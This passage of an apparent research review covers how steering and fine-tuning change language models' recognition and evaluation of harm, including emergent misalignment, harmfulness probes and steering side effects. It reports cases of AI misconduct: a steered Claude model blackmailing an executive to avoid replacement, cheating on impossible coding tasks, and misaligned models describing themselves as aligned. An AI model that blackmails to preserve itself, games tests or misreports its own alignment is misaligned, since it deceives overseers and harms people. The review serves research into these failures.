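Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. Steering in the opposite direction removed these gains or turned them into losses, so the side effects partly depend on what the direction encodes. The concepts weren't chosen to be evaluative, but prompting could be a useful baseline for edits of value. For example, a researcher could check whether steering changes a model's evaluation of cheese with fewer side effects than a prompt telling the model to hate cheese.

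A good MMLU score isn't enough to show that a model still recognises things after the edit. If a researcher edits only the tokens for arsenic, the edit won't affect questions that don't mention arsenic, so the score will stay the same even if the model can no longer recognise arsenic.

### Removing sentiment from the names of groups

In an early attempt in 2020, Chris Sweeney and Maryam Najafian tried to remove positive and negative sentiment from the embeddings of words for demographic groups while preserving the words' meaning. They used adversarial learning, which trains one part of a system to predict a property and another to make that prediction fail. They reported that the edited embeddings kept their semantic accuracy and made sentiment predictions fairer.

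Their study measured both evaluation and meaning, but a word embedding only shows how a group's name relates to other words. It can't define the group or answer questions about it. Semantic accuracy across a whole vocabulary could also stay high even if a few edited names lost some of their meaning.

Adversarial learning can also appear to remove more than it does. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used it to hide writers' demographic attributes from a text classifier. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards still recovered the attributes well above chance. A test of sentiment removal therefore needs a newly trained probe, not just the adversary used in training.

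### Harm recognition after narrow fine-tuning

Further training, or fine-tuning, can also change how a model treats good and bad things. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. The model might no longer recognise harm, or it might still recognise harm and cause it anyway.

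In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B on six such datasets. Each copy then rated the harmfulness of answers from all six on a scale from 1 to 5. The copies rated harmless answers as more harmful than a separate judge model did, and harmful answers as less harmful. The training could have weakened their recognition of harm, but models that were uncertain and gave ratings near the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern. Ratings by the original model would help to distinguish these explanations.

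Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the models still recognise harm. They showed each model one of its own answers and an alternative, one harmful and the other harmless, and asked which it would be more likely to write. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% when it was very harmful. The model trained on financial advice did the reverse, picking 99% of its very harmful answers and few of its harmless ones. Both models must have distinguished the two kinds of answer to do this, although they might have done so by tone alone.

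The experiment also shows that a model's description of itself is a poor test of recognition. The insecure-code model always said it resembled an aligned AI more than a misaligned one, yet for 65% of the questions, at least one of its ten answers was harmful. Other models describe themselves more accurately. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53, then fell to 0.19 after further training on correct answers or secure code.

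A model's moral verdicts can change along with its conduct. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas in which both rule-based and outcome-based ethics reject a harmful act. Models narrowly fine-tuned for antisocial traits endorsed the act in 44.3% of cases on average, compared with 22.3% for the original models. A model could endorse the act and still recognise what the act involves, so this is a change in evaluation but not necessarily in recognition.

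Beliefs about facts may shift too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) trained truth probes and scaled them so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1. In Llama-3.3-70B, emergent misalignment raised the scores of false statements about historical evil by 0.28. Training models to play historical figures such as Darwin raised scores by only 0.05 for false statements those figures would have believed. When challenged, the misaligned model defended 56% of its false statements, compared with 14% for the models trained on role-play.

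The largest increases were for denials of atrocities and endorsements of people who committed them. Unlike the denials, which are factual errors, the endorsements are evaluations. Truth directions can overlap with approval, so some of the increase may reflect approval rather than belief. Still, the model's defence of these statements suggests that narrow fine-tuning can disturb a model's knowledge of facts closely tied to value, which questions about unrelated facts would not detect.

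A model can become misaligned without losing its knowledge. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to assert false facts. The resulting models tended to be more misaligned when they still represented the true fact more strongly than the false one, and they showed no clear loss of other knowledge. Training on one false claim about Pluto caused more misalignment than this pattern predicts.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model comply with harmful requests, and the evidence that the model still represents harm is clearer here. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted harmfulness probes to eight chat models and applied them, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuning data included general instructions and maths problems. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at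 least ten percentage points in 84 of the fine-tuned versions.

At the last token of the request, the original probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.9987 in every version, including a Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt template, just before the reply, versions that refused much less often kept a median of 38% of the original distance between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the others.

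Some of this decline is unrelated to harm, since a probe for request length also lost separation at the end of the template. It kept 58% of its separation in the versions that refused much less and 72% in the others. But the harmfulness reading followed the change in refusals much more closely. These results fit the earlier evidence that models encode harm and refusal at different tokens. They show that a probe can still detect harm, but not that the fine-tuned models would call the requests harmful if asked.

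The weights that produce harmful answers may also be partly separate. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared a model with a copy from which the researchers had removed weights tied to harmful output. After both went through narrow fine-tuning, the copy gave much more aligned answers to ordinary questions than the original did.

### Why edits fail or overshoot

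An edit can fail because there is no single direction for the property. Braun tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in a Llama-2 chat model. Their effects varied between prompts, and earlier work had found that steering can have the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions.

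In the shared version of the toy meals and films, the difference between good and bad is the same for both kinds, so each kind's difference matches the average exactly. In the concept-bound version, the average difference, (0, 1, 1), has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the difference for either kind, so pushing a film along the average wastes part of the push on the direction for meals.

An edit can also fail because the researcher's estimate of the direction is poor. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured how well the examples determine a direction using a signal-to-noise ratio,

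SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋),

where μ is the difference of means and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the positive and negative activations. If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 1, the ratio is 2. If each variance is 10, it falls to 0.2.

Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the models' answers. In simulations with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference of means matched that direction, and it barely depended on how much the underlying features overlapped. This suggests that steering often fails because the estimated direction is wrong, though the evidence from real models is only a correlation.

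A probe can classify examples well even when its direction is badly estimated. With eight stories on each side of a contrast, Scherbakov and colleagues found directions that classified new stories with a median AUC of 0.81–0.93, depending on the model. But two directions computed from different sets of that size had a cosine similarity of only 0.39–0.47. If the errors in the two are unrelated, more than half of each direction's squared length is noise. With 128 stories on each side, the similarity rose to 0.91–0.93. Researchers should therefore check that a value direction is stable before attributing the side effects of editing it to how the model represents value.

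Steering along even a well-estimated direction can push a model too far. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the Claude study, describes tests on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an executive about an affair to avoid being replaced. Moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Measuring only blackmail would have made strong steering look safer than moderate steering.

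Steering can also have a large effect while the model's text stays calm. Steering toward desperation made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes with calm, methodical reasoning and no sign of emotion. A test that checked only the tone or fluency of the replies would have missed the increase in cheating.

Some edits do something different from what their designers intended. Razdan and Balamurugan studied one that filters out variation associated with a trait and then doubles what remains. If the filter shrinks a deviation to 0.9 of its original size, doubling brings it to 1.8 times that size. At the standard settings, all 21 versions of the edit enlarged every deviation. Removing only the filter changed 285 of 480 replies but had no consistent effect on how strongly they expressed the trait. Comparing an edited model with the original doesn't show which part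 of the edit caused the change.

Researchers can sometimes predict side effects before steering. Ong and colleagues used ordinary, unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer affects a later one, then applied probes for other behaviours to the predicted result. When the method flagged a side effect as large, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68–78% of the time. The method needs only a steering direction and a probe for the affected property, so it could also help predict whether steering a model to evaluate arsenic more favourably would change its representation of what arsenic is.
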